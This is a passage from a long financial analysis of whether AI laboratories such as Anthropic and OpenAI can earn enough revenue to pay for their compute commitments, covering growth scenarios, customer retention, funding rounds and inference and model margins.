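OpenAI told investors in April that it plans to have 30 gigawatts of electrical power by 2030 (Parekh 2026, *AI*). At Amodei's price per gigawatt, running all of it would cost $300bn to $450bn a year and require $600bn to $900bn of revenue.

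The claim that a laboratory would have to match the world's largest companies has a fair basis in what OpenAI hopes to build, but much less in what the laboratories have signed. OpenAI expects revenue of $350bn in 2030, which would leave it with a compute share of about 84% on the straight-line path. That looks unworkable, but Stan points out that partners finance much of the building, so OpenAI may not have to pay all of the $856bn by 2030.

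### The case against a single laboratory

In November 2025, HSBC analysts estimated that OpenAI would be $207bn short of the money it needed by 2030 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won’t make money by 2030*). They put OpenAI's cloud and infrastructure costs at $792bn between late 2025 and 2030, and at $1.4tn by 2033. They expected its revenue to grow to more than $213bn in 2030.

The estimate is worrying because HSBC found that the money would run out even if the AI companies were very successful. It expected 44% of the world's adults to be using OpenAI's products by 2030, up from 10% in 2025, and the AI companies to win a share of digital advertising.

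The required-revenue formula also shows a shortfall on HSBC's numbers. A bill of $792bn over slightly more than five years is about $150bn a year, which requires $300bn of annual revenue if compute takes 50% of it. HSBC's revenue forecast is well below that even in the final year, 2030. The gap wouldn't close soon afterwards, because the remaining $608bn falls in 2031 to 2033, at $203bn a year, and revenue would have to nearly double from its 2030 level to meet the requirement.

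The weak point of HSBC's estimate is its assumptions. HSBC assumed that 10% of users would pay for a subscription in 2030, and it calculated that 20% would bring in another $194bn, enough to close almost the whole gap. Nobody in 2025 could have known which figure was right. PYMNTS's *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing* reports that the analysts also called OpenAI's freedom to adjust its commitments an "unknown parameter". OpenAI could also close the gap by spending less than planned, if its commitments allow it.

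OpenAI's more recent forecast, from July, has 64% more revenue in 2030 than HSBC expected and only slightly higher compute costs, yet it still shows $278bn flowing out between 2026 and 2030. In May the company had expected $305bn. The $278bn isn't directly comparable with HSBC's $207bn, because HSBC subtracted money that OpenAI already had or could expect. But even with far higher sales than its critics forecast, OpenAI more or less concedes their main point, that it needs a large amount of outside money, and disputes only that investors will refuse to provide it.

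Most of OpenAI's cash need falls after 2027, according to the latest figures. *OpenAI 料今年現金消耗達 450 億美元* (陳, 2026) reports that the company now expects to use $45bn of cash in 2026 and $40bn in 2027. If the July total still holds, that leaves about $193bn for 2028 to 2030. The same forecast puts revenue at $105bn in 2027, nearly three times the $36bn expected for 2026. Revenue would then have to grow about 49% a year to reach $350bn by 2030.

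Groundbreaker (2026) argues in *The Teaser Period* that a laboratory looks financially healthier than it is until its compute is delivered, because payments start only then, typically two to three years after signing. Groundbreaker compares this with American subprime mortgages before 2008, which had a low rate for two years, after which payments rose by 30% to 50%. Lenders and borrowers both assumed they would find a solution before the increase.

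The figures for Anthropic support the part of the mortgage comparison about dates. Anthropic spent $9.9bn on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of about $39bn a year, and $70.7bn falls due over the following twelve months. That increase of about 80% is steeper than the one the mortgage borrowers faced. The comparison fails on income, because a homeowner's wages rarely jump, whereas Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was 12 times what it had been a year earlier. If revenue also rises by 80%, compute will take the same share of it. Groundbreaker is right that today's results reveal little about 2028, but this weakens the case for a bubble as well as the case against one.

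The same essay asks how OpenAI could sign $1.4tn of compute commitments with some $40bn of run-rate revenue. Like the ratios for Anthropic, this ratio of 35 compares a multi-year total with one year's revenue, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI must become 35 times larger. The average yearly bill is 4.4 times its revenue. If compute took 50% of revenue, OpenAI would have to grow about ninefold to cover that bill, which is hard enough to support the essay's argument without the ratio of 35.

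A multi-year commitment can look alarmingly large next to a young company's annual revenue. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) looked at the suppliers in these deals and found that one of the largest commitments was 3,133 times the annual revenue of Nscale, the cloud company that is to provide the capacity. The ratio is that high mostly because Nscale has barely started selling.

New Constructs, an investment research firm, produced the most extreme figure for a single laboratory. It calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $3.6tn in 2035 to be worth $2tn. 吕 reports that this is 1.4 times the combined revenue of seven technology giants, including Apple and Microsoft. This is an argument about overpricing rather than compute commitments, since Anthropic could pay for all its compute with a small fraction of that revenue.

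The $3.6tn also depends heavily on the assumed profit margin. New Constructs looks for $358bn of after-tax operating profit, which is 10% of that revenue. At a 30% margin, Anthropic would need about $1.2tn of revenue, still much more than Amazon has today. The margin therefore matters to anyone buying at a $2tn valuation.

### When the revenue comes late

The formula so far covers only whether revenue is large enough. When the revenue arrives also matters, because laboratories order compute so far ahead.

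Patel had asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if it expected enormously capable AI within a few years. Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at roughly $10bn a year at the start of 2026. On that trend it would reach $100bn at the end of 2026 and $1tn at the end of 2027. He then imagined the company trusting the trend and ordering $1tn of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027.

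If the growth came one year late, revenue at the end of 2027 would be $100bn and the compute bill would be $1 trillion. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250bn, a quarter of the bill. The company would go bankrupt in both cases, even with sales growing faster than those of almost any business in history.

If revenue multiplies by G each year and arrives *d* years late, it is too small by a factor of G^*d*.

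| Yearly growth | Six months late | One year late | Two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 times | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |

Similarly, if the laboratory plans for revenue to grow by a factor of G each year but revenue grows by a factor of H, then after *n* years it is too small by a factor of (G/H)^*n*. In Amodei's case, where revenue grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it is too small by a factor of (10/5)², or four, after two years.

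Amodei's example is unusually harsh because the compute order takes up all of the expected revenue, so he says that even $800bn of revenue wouldn't save the company. A laboratory that plans to spend 50% of its revenue on compute has some margin. If its other costs are a third of revenue, it breaks even at a compute share of 67%, so revenue can be 25% below plan before it loses money. If revenue is growing tenfold a year, a delay of about six weeks would erase that margin. It would take a delay of five months if revenue doubles each year, and about nine months if it grows 45% a year.

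Very fast growth is the best evidence the defenders of this spending have, but it also makes a mistimed order very expensive. The danger depends on how much growth a laboratory has ordered compute for, and Anthropic's contracts require far less than tenfold growth. Reaching the target of $284bn in revenue in 2030 would take growth of about 45% a year. If Anthropic reached that target a year late, its 2030 revenue would be $196bn. With a $142bn compute bill and $65bn of other costs, it would lose about $11bn, which a company of that size could probably survive.

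This fits what Amodei said at a conference in December 2025. EconoTimes reports him saying that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, which means actual revenue should exceed it nine times out of ten. Planning this cautiously may send customers to a competitor if Anthropic can't give them enough capacity, and how well it protects the company depends on how accurate the forecast is. Amodei also said this before Anthropic signed most of the contracts in the schedule, so it's weak evidence about those.

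### How long cash and new equity last

A laboratory with money in the bank can pay its bills through a bad year. The amount it uses up in year *t* is

gap(*t*) = B(*t*) + O(*t*) − R(*t*)

where O(*t*) is its other costs and R(*t*) is now its actual revenue. It defaults when the gaps add up to more than its cash and whatever else it can raise.

Suppose that Anthropic still had its mid-2026 cash of $122bn in October, when the payment schedule begins (it actually had $131.9bn by then), and that its compute bill follows the straight line. Suppose also that its other costs start at a third of third-quarter revenue, about $23bn a year, and grow only as revenue grows.

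| Revenue after September 2026 | What happens to the $122bn |
|---|---|
| grows 45% a year | Anthropic uses less than $25bn before it breaks even in 2029 |
| stays at $67.8bn a year | runs out around the middle of 2029 |
| falls at once by half and stays there | runs out around the middle of 2028 |

This crude calculation leaves out taxes, interest, chip purchases and any compute Anthropic rents on short contracts, and it ignores that some staff costs are paid in shares. Even so, the middle row shows, surprisingly, that a laboratory that owes $900.9bn could stop growing and still pay everyone for more than two and a half years.

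The bottom row is the worrying case. Kahn's point that Anthropic's customers can leave whenever they like, while Anthropic can't leave its compute commitments, applies mainly to this case. Cheaper rival models could cause it, and Anthropic would then have less than two years to cut its costs, renegotiate or find new funding.

In November 2026, Anthropic set terms for a public offering of up to $64.35bn before fees, alongside a separate $26bn placement, EconoTimes reports. Adding that $90bn of new equity (money from selling shares) to the no-growth case moves the date from mid-2029 to about mid-2030. The delay is only one year because the compute bill has risen so much by then.

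Equity is also hardest to raise when a company needs it. OpenAI raised $122bn in March 2026 at a valuation of $852bn, a record for a private company. In September it set out to raise $30bn at $1.4tn, then cut its target to $20bn at $1.25tn. It had raised about $11bn by early November, and the round was still incomplete at the start of December, according to Huxiu's *警惕OpenAI，成为AI产业下一个“大雷”* (2026). At the rate OpenAI expects to use cash in 2027, the full $20bn would last six months.

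One slow funding round doesn't show that investors are no longer willing to provide money. OpenAI was asking for a price almost 50% higher than in March, and investors could now buy Anthropic's shares instead. OpenAI could probably raise more by accepting a lower valuation, in which case its existing shareholders would bear the cost before its suppliers did.

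## Whether revenue can grow fast enough

To pay for the compute it has signed for with half its revenue, Anthropic must increase its sales by about 45% a year until 2030. Its sales grew by more than 1,100% in the year to September 2026. The target looks easy compared with that record, but very hard compared with the growth of other companies that reached Anthropic's present size.

### What the laboratories sell now

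The most reliable measure of a company's revenue is recognised revenue in audited accounts. Anthropic's audited accounts end in December 2025. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $400m in 2024 to $4.6bn in 2025. The 2026 figures in the prospectus are unaudited, as Rijo notes, but they follow the same accounting rules, and investors can sue if they are false.

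Anthropic's first-half revenue rose from $1.16bn in 2025 to $16.3bn in 2026. The quarterly figures come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is full-year revenue minus revenue for the first nine months.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Added since the previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4bn | – | – |
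| October to December 2025 | $2.0bn | $0.7bn | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7bn | $2.7bn | 132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6bn | $6.8bn | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0bn | $5.4bn | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed last quarter, in dollars as well as in percentage terms. But revenue had grown at almost the same rate at the end of 2025, and growth then sped up, so one slower quarter is weak evidence that the boom is ending.

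Run-rate revenue is more up to date but easier to misread. Anthropic calculates it by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees, as Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. The result was about $81bn at the end of October 2026, compared with $67.8bn from multiplying third-quarter revenue by four.

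A run rate can overstate annual revenue because it assumes that one busy month will last all year. Anthropic's run rate can also include fees from customers the company later finds to be breaking its rules. Sacra reports that such customers supplied 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. When a company is growing quickly, though, its run rate can be far below what it goes on to earn. Anthropic's was about $9bn at the end of 2025, and the company booked $33.2bn in the next nine months.

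A series of run rates can still show changes within a quarter. Anthropic's run rate reached $65bn at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and about $71bn at the end of September, by Ehsan's calculation. It therefore rose by about $6bn in two months, then by $10bn in October alone. Mowshowitz had attributed the slow summer growth to better models from rivals and perhaps to the season, and expected growth to pick up. It did in October, but this doesn't show which cause was right, because Anthropic released a new model in late September, just as the summer ended.

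OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10bn in the third quarter of 2026, after a period of slower growth, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that its run rate was about $50bn at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own target. That implies a target of a little over $60bn. In 2025 OpenAI beat its forecast, taking in $13.1bn against an expected $10bn, as CNBC reported in February 2026.

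The press report that Forlini cites partly blames the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. But GPT-6.2 came out only in mid-November, so it can't explain why October was flat. OpenAI points to business customers, whose run rate doubled in the third quarter, and to growing advertising sales.

OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate, but a rough check against quarterly revenue seems to support the figure. Axios gives the run rate as $40bn in early August, near the middle of a quarter in which OpenAI took in $10bn, and four times that revenue is also $40bn.

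If the run rate stays at $50bn through December, OpenAI will book about $12.5bn in the fourth quarter. That is 25% more than in the third quarter, so the quarterly totals alone would not show that sales had stopped growing after September.

Comparing the two companies' revenue also requires adjusting for sales through cloud partners. Anthropic counts the partner's cut as revenue, but OpenAI does not, as INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch* also notes. If, hypothetically, a third of Anthropic's sales went through partners that kept 20%, Anthropic's revenue would be about 7% lower under OpenAI's method. That difference matters for comparing share prices, but it is small relative to Anthropic's growth, since its run rate rose by that much in half of October.

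### Extending the trend

Anthropic's revenue growth has to slow from its recent rate of 47% a quarter. If growth continued at that rate, revenue would be about $28tn in 2030, close to the present output of the United States economy. Any forecast therefore depends on how quickly growth slows.

Let *g* be the latest quarter's growth rate, and suppose that each quarter's rate is a fixed fraction *r* of the one before. Quarterly revenue after *k* quarters is then

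Q(*k*) = Q(0) × (1 + *gr*) × (1 + *gr*²) × … × (1 + *gr*^*k*)

Starting from the third quarter's $17.0bn and 47% growth, small changes in *r* make an enormous difference:

| Each quarter's growth rate, as a share of the last | Growth next quarter | Revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 42% | $1.4tn |
| 80% | 37% | $351bn |
| 70% | 33% | $184bn |
| 32%, as in the third quarter of 2026 | 15% | $84bn |

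Anthropic needs $284bn in 2030, which falls between the second and third rows. Those two rows differ by only about four percentage points in the next quarter, and a holiday season or a new model could make a bigger difference than that. Nobody can tell from the record so far which row Anthropic is following.

If Anthropic's quarterly revenue keeps rising by $5.4bn each quarter, as it did in the third quarter, the company will take in about $403bn in 2030. It could then cover its signed contracts even though its growth rate would fall to 32% next quarter and to around 6% by 2030. This is the best argument from the trend because it doesn't assume compound growth, but it requires 17 such increases in a row, and Anthropic has had only two that large.

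### How other companies grew at this size

Another method is to compare Anthropic with companies that already had sales of $60bn to $70bn a year. The table shows how Anthropic's revenue would grow from its third-quarter run rate of $67.8bn if it matched the later growth of five of the most successful, based on their annual reports.

| Company | Revenue | Growth in that year | Yearly growth over the next four years | Anthropic's 2030 revenue at that pace |
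|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2010 | $65bn | 52% | 29% | $184bn |
| Amazon, 2012 | $61bn | 27% | 22% | $147bn |
| Alphabet (Google), 2014 | $66bn | 19% | 20% | $137bn |
| Meta (Facebook), 2019 | $71bn | 27% | 18% | $127bn |
| Nvidia, year to January 2024 | $61bn | 126% | 88% (two years only) | $785bn |

If Anthropic's revenue grew as fast as Apple's, Amazon's, Alphabet's or Meta's did, it would fall well short of $284bn. It would even fall short of the $203bn needed if Anthropic spent 70% of its revenue on compute. The comparison is also a favorable one, because most firms with $65bn of sales grow far more slowly than these four.

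Only Nvidia's growth rate would be enough. But Nvidia's sales come from the same AI spending that may be a bubble, so its record isn't independent evidence that such growth lasts.

The weakness of this method is that it matches companies by size and ignores how fast they were already growing. The two companies in the table that were growing fastest at the start, Nvidia and Apple, also grew fastest afterwards. Anthropic was growing about nine times as fast as Nvidia had been when it passed $65bn, far faster than any company in the table. The precedents are a good reason to start out sceptical, but they are a poor guide to how much Anthropic's growth rate of 1,100% should reduce that scepticism.

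OpenAI has a weaker case for expecting unusually fast growth, because its revenue did not grow in October and November. To get from a run rate of $50bn to the $350bn it forecasts for 2030, it must grow about 72% a year. At Apple's pace, it would reach about $126bn.

### Building up from customers

A forecast can also start from the number of customers and what each one spends. Sacra reports that 74% of Anthropic's revenue came from the 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers. If the split was the same in the third quarter, the large customers were spending an average of about $4.2m a year each and the small ones about $440.

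The three cases below are illustrations, with round numbers chosen to show what each outcome would take.

| Case for 2030 | Large customers | Average spending | From small customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price cuts cancel out extra use | 24,000 | $4.2m | $18bn | $119bn |
| Moderate growth | 30,000 | $7m | $30bn | $240bn |
| AI takes over much office work | 50,000 | $12m | $60bn | $660bn |

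If an employee costs $120,000 a year, these amounts would pay for 35 people ($4.2m) or 100 people ($12m). A bank with 10,000 office workers could save $12m by doing without 1% of them, but a company with 500 would have to do without a fifth. The highest case needs 50,000 customers spending an average of $12m, and the United States has only about 20,000 companies with 500 or more employees. Many of the customers would therefore have to be abroad or spend the equivalent of a large part of their payroll.

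Technology budgets are a tighter limit than payrolls. In a survey of 820 buyers, 63% put a tenth or less of their technology budget into AI, although 78% planned to spend more in the next year, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. The research firm Gartner expected the world to spend a little over $6tn on information technology in 2026, including phones and the data centres themselves. A tenth of that is about $600bn, shared among all AI suppliers, and Anthropic's $284bn would be nearly half of it. Revenue much above the middle case would therefore have to come largely out of what companies now spend on wages.

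The three methods give wide ranges for 2030 revenue. Extending the trend gives $84bn to $1.4tn, comparison with past companies gives $127bn to $785bn, and building up from customers gives $119bn to $660bn. The required revenue falls inside all three ranges, so forecasts of this kind cannot prove or refute the bubble claim. The lower figures have precedents, but to reach $284bn Anthropic would have to outgrow Apple in its best years by a wide margin. That is possible, but expecting it requires support beyond the trend, such as evidence that customers are staying.

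### How firmly customers are attached

Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, while most of its compute bill is fixed. It had more than 950 customers spending over $100,000 in September 2025 and more than 11,900 a year later. More than nine in ten of the latter group have been large customers for less than a year, and many have probably never had to decide whether to renew at their present level of spending.

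The best evidence of customer loyalty is *net revenue retention*, which compares what a company's customers from a year ago pay now with what they paid then, counting those who left as zero. Anthropic's was about 900% in September 2026, so a group of customers that had paid $1m a year earlier was now paying about $9m. Since total revenue rose about twelvefold, older customers must account for roughly 70% of it.

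Net revenue retention that high would be hard to reach if the product disappointed most of the people who tried it. But it is an average, so a few customers whose spending grew a hundredfold could offset the loss of many others. It also covers a year in which nearly everyone was trying out AI. A forecaster would most like to know the share of customers who stopped or cut back, which net revenue retention doesn't show.

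Anthropic has become less dependent on a few buyers. According to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%, and the top five supplied about 25%. Sacra's figures imply that the top five's share fell from just under 30% in the first half to 21% in the third quarter. Losing all five would still cost Anthropic about $14bn a year, but the company would now survive it.

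Anthropic's efforts to commit customers to long contracts have had less effect. Remaining performance obligations, the sales that customers have already committed to, rose from $10.8bn in June to $13.8bn in September. Revenue rose faster, so these obligations fell from about 2.8 months of revenue at each quarter's pace to about 2.4 months. Anthropic was signing more long contracts, but an even larger amount of business was coming in without them.

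Some customers do switch providers. Sacra, citing *Forbes*, reports that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product. Many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work to whichever has the better model. The periods of slower growth at the two companies in 2026 fit this pattern, because each followed complaints about the company's models or strong releases by a rival, though the timing at OpenAI only partly matches.

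Where departing customers go matters a great deal to the bubble claim. If they switch from Anthropic to OpenAI, the data centres stay full. Customers who switch to *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, still need chips, but they pay less, and neither laboratory receives the money.

There is some evidence of moves to open-weight models, but it is limited. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. American companies such as Fireworks now run a newer Moonshot model on machines in the United States and promise to keep no customer data, which removes a common objection to Chinese models. Amazon released an open model, Ergo, in December 2026, and Forlini reports that it was well received in its first days. Anthropic's revenue has not yet fallen as a result of any of this. *Anthropic's growth slowed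 and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced the company's third-quarter sales by about $600m. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%, so price pressure from cheaper rivals can explain only a small part of the slowdown.

### Whether customers get their money's worth

Customers who gain nothing from AI will eventually stop paying for it, even if they signed up quickly. By the middle of 2026, many companies were complaining about their AI bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the worry about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

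But Anthropic's revenue rose by another $5.4bn in the quarter after those complaints. Either the dissatisfied companies were not the ones spending the most, or they expected to benefit later. A survey of all companies that have tried AI is weak evidence about the 11,900 that supply most of Anthropic's revenue.

Programming provides better evidence, because it is one of the main uses of Claude and researchers can count the output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered staff to double their output with AI. The number of *pull requests* (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra work wasn't obviously worse. But developers can meet such a target by splitting one change into two, and the study covers only one firm.

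The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang also studied later stages of software development. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. The two studies are compatible because AI can write code much faster, but people still have to decide what to build, check the result and find users for it, and those steps now slow the whole process.

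Critics can fairly cite the gap between 180% and 30% against claims that AI has multiplied programmers' productivity, but the gap doesn't show that customers are overpaying. If a developer who costs $150,000 a year ships 30% more, the gain is worth up to $45,000. The flat downloads suggest that the extra releases are worth less than the old ones, but even a tenth of that gain, $4,500, would cover Anthropic's most expensive individual subscription, which costs $2,400 a year at Sacra's prices.

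The calculation looks different for heavy users who pay by the amount of text the model processes. If a company's bill is $30,000 per developer, the full $45,000 gain would cover it but the reduced gain would not. The required revenue assumes that Anthropic's sales grow about fourfold by 2030. Customers would then have to find many more uses as good as the present ones, or remove the delays in checking and releasing that keep the gain at 30%. The studies support today's revenue better than they support the 2030 forecast.

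### What the next four quarters could show

Anthropic's contracts make 2027 the hardest year. It needs about $152bn of revenue that year for compute spending to equal half of revenue, or $109bn for it to equal 70%. Working back from these totals gives a revenue level to look for in the third quarter of 2027.

| Revenue in July to September 2027 | Average growth per quarter | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
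| above $41bn | more than 25% | on course to pay for compute with half of revenue |
| $29bn to $41bn | 14% to 25% | can pay, with little or no profit |
| $17bn to $29bn | up to 14% | probably pays part of the bill from savings |
| below $17bn | negative | customers are leaving while the bill rises |

A result in the top row would be strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic will default, because the forecast would no longer depend on unprecedented growth. After 2027, Anthropic's revenue would need to grow by 29%, 22% and 18% a year, about what Apple, Amazon and Alphabet managed, although from a much larger base. The result would be weaker evidence against overbuilding, because other companies are building too, and almost no evidence against overpricing, because the share price may already assume such growth.

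The bottom two rows would support the bubble claim only if weak demand, rather than a shortage of compute, caused the low revenue. Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute". If suppliers deliver machines late, revenue will disappoint even though customers are waiting. A shortage would keep prices firm and leave few machines idle, whereas weak demand would lead to discounts and spare capacity.

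It also helps to add the two laboratories' revenue together, so that a customer who switches between them doesn't look like a gain or loss for the industry. The total rose by nearly half, from about $18bn in the second quarter of 2026 to about $27bn in the third. If Anthropic slows in 2027 while the total keeps rising, the problem is specific to Anthropic. If the total stalls for two consecutive quarters and Google's AI sales don't make up the difference, the case that the industry has overbuilt becomes much stronger. A single flat quarter would be weaker evidence, since Anthropic's growth recovered in October after a weak August and September.

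## Whether running the models for customers is profitable

People who reject the bubble claim often argue that AI labs sell each answer for more than it costs to produce. On this view, the losses come from training ever larger models and would shrink if that spending slowed. If they are right, new customers help to pay the compute bill, whereas selling answers below cost would make the losses grow with each new customer.

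Understanding AI, a newsletter, explains the difference by comparing Amazon with MoviePass, a cinema subscription service. Both lost a great deal of money. Amazon might have paid $7 or $8 for a CD that it sold for $9.95, but it made losses because it kept expanding into new markets. MoviePass charged $9.95 a month and paid full price for its customers' tickets, which typically cost it more than the subscription brought in. Obsolete, another newsletter, applies the same reasoning to OpenAI. A company can grow its way out of very high fixed costs if it makes money on its average customer, but otherwise growth makes it go broke faster.

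*Obsolete* was answering Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry who had repeatedly said that OpenAI loses money on its typical customer. According to *Obsolete*, Zitron then argued that the margin should also include the cost of training. Both positions make sense, but *Obsolete*'s is about whether revenue covers the cost of running the models, and Zitron's is about whether it also covers training.

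### Three margins from one set of numbers

A hypothetical laboratory spent $3bn last year to train model A. This year it sells $10bn of answers from model A and spends $4bn on the compute that produces them. It also spends $12bn on research and training for model B, which goes on sale next year. R stands for revenue, I for the cost of inference, and T(A) and T(B) for the cost of developing each model.

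| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inference margin | (R − I) / R | 60% |
| Model margin, after training the model on sale | (R − I − T(A)) / R | 30% |
| Company margin, after research on the next model | (R − I − T(B)) / R | −60% |

The company margin leaves out T(A) because the laboratory paid that last year. All three margins leave out sales and office costs, which would lower them. Using different margins, a critic and the company's chief executive could truthfully report a loss of 60 cents and a profit of 60 cents, respectively, on each dollar of sales.

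*Gross margin* is the fraction of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, but analysts disagree about which costs are direct. In June 2026, PitchBook subtracted all of Anthropic's expected compute costs, including training, and got a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. Subtracting only the $2.4bn that Kahn gives as the cost of serving customers gives a margin of 85% for the first half of the year. The same percentage appears in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

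### Each model as a business of its own

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both defended their companies' losses by considering each model's finances separately. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) summarises their argument that a company can lose money every year even if each model earns enough to cover its own development, because it spends those earnings, and more, on developing the next, bigger model.

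Here is how that works for models A and B, if the laboratory stops after two generations:

| Year | Revenue | Inference | Development | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: develops A | – | – | $3bn | −$3bn |
| 2: sells A, develops B | $10bn | $4bn | $12bn | −$6bn |
| 3: sells B | $40bn | $16bn | – | +$24bn |

Over its life, model A makes a profit of $3bn and model B makes $12bn, which add up to the $15bn total of the yearly results. Yet the company's losses double in year 2. If it had also developed a model C in year 3, for $48bn, it would have lost $24bn that year. The yearly results show a profit only when development spending stops growing so fast.

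This account depends on model B selling as planned. Several ordinary misfortunes would turn its $12bn profit into a loss:

| What happens to model B | Revenue | Inference | Development | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sells for a year, as planned | $40bn | $16bn | $12bn | +$12bn |
| customers leave for a better rival after four months | $13.3bn | $5.3bn | $12bn | −$4bn |
| rivals' price cuts force the laboratory to halve its price | $20bn | $16bn | $12bn | −$8bn |
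| customers use it no more than model A | $10bn | $4bn | $12bn | −$6bn |

Model B needs six months on sale to earn back its development cost. If it stays on sale for the full year, it can still break even after a price cut of up to 30%. The bottom row is the most dangerous for a company that keeps scaling up, because each model costs four times as much as the one before, and one that sells poorly can erase all the earnings from earlier models. In that row, the $3bn earned on model A covers only half of the $6bn loss on model B.

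### How the account fared at OpenAI

Sevilla and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tested the argument on GPT-5 and the products OpenAI sold alongside it between August and December 2025. They estimated the figures from press reports and revised them in March 2026. OpenAI took in about $6bn over those four months and spent about $4bn on inference, for an inference margin of roughly 30%. Staff, marketing and office costs used up most of the remaining $2bn, so the company roughly broke even before research spending.

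OpenAI had also spent about $5bn on research and development in the four months before it launched GPT-5. Charging all of that to GPT-5 gives a model margin of about −50%. At $2bn every four months, the model would have needed ten months to earn back the $5bn, but OpenAI released a successor after four. By then, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5.

Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the $5bn is the weakest part of this estimate. GPT-5 drew on research from before those four months, and some of the $5bn probably helped later models. A laboratory also keeps most of its customers when it replaces its own model, rather than losing them to a rival. Still, before staff and marketing costs, GPT-5 breaks even only if $3bn of the $5bn is assigned to other models.

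OpenAI's accounts for the whole of 2025 look worse. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says that Zitron obtained the audited figures and the *Financial Times* verified them. Revenue was $13.07bn and costs were $34bn, for an operating loss of $20.92bn, or $1.60 for every dollar of sales. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports that inference costs quadrupled to $8.4bn and that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, so growth did not make each dollar of sales more profitable that year.

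Free users account for much of the low margin. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that only about $4.5bn of OpenAI's 2025 inference spending went on paying users. Counting only that spending, the inference margin is about 66%, twice the adjusted figure. This weakens the MoviePass comparison, since OpenAI seems to make money on the average paying customer. But OpenAI finds its paying customers among its free users, so it could not simply drop them. Advertising might eventually cover the cost of serving them, and Sevilla and colleagues thought it could bring in $2bn to $15bn a year.

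OpenAI expects to use $45bn of cash in 2026, on revenue of $36bn. Even if it earned an inference margin of 66% on all of that revenue, it would make only about $24bn, so it would still depend on investors to pay for development.

### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's accounts are the defenders' best evidence. The useful ratio is revenue per dollar spent on compute, which the company calls compute efficiency. It counts all compute, including compute used for research. Some entries below are calculated from growth rates.

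| Quarter | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $2.0bn | about $3.0bn | 0.7 | – |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | 1.4 | −$1.7bn |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 2.1 | +$1.0bn |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 1.7 | −$0.6bn |

Anthropic's compute cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later, it cost 55% of revenue, according to Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, which Williams (2026) discusses in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

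Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, which excludes pay in shares, non-cash donations and some legal settlements. On that measure it made $1.62bn in the first half of 2026, as Tully reports, and $4.1bn in the first nine months, according to 吕. The adjusted figure is more useful for judging the risk of default, because paying staff in shares doesn't use up cash, but it is too high for judging the share price, because those shares dilute other shareholders' stakes.

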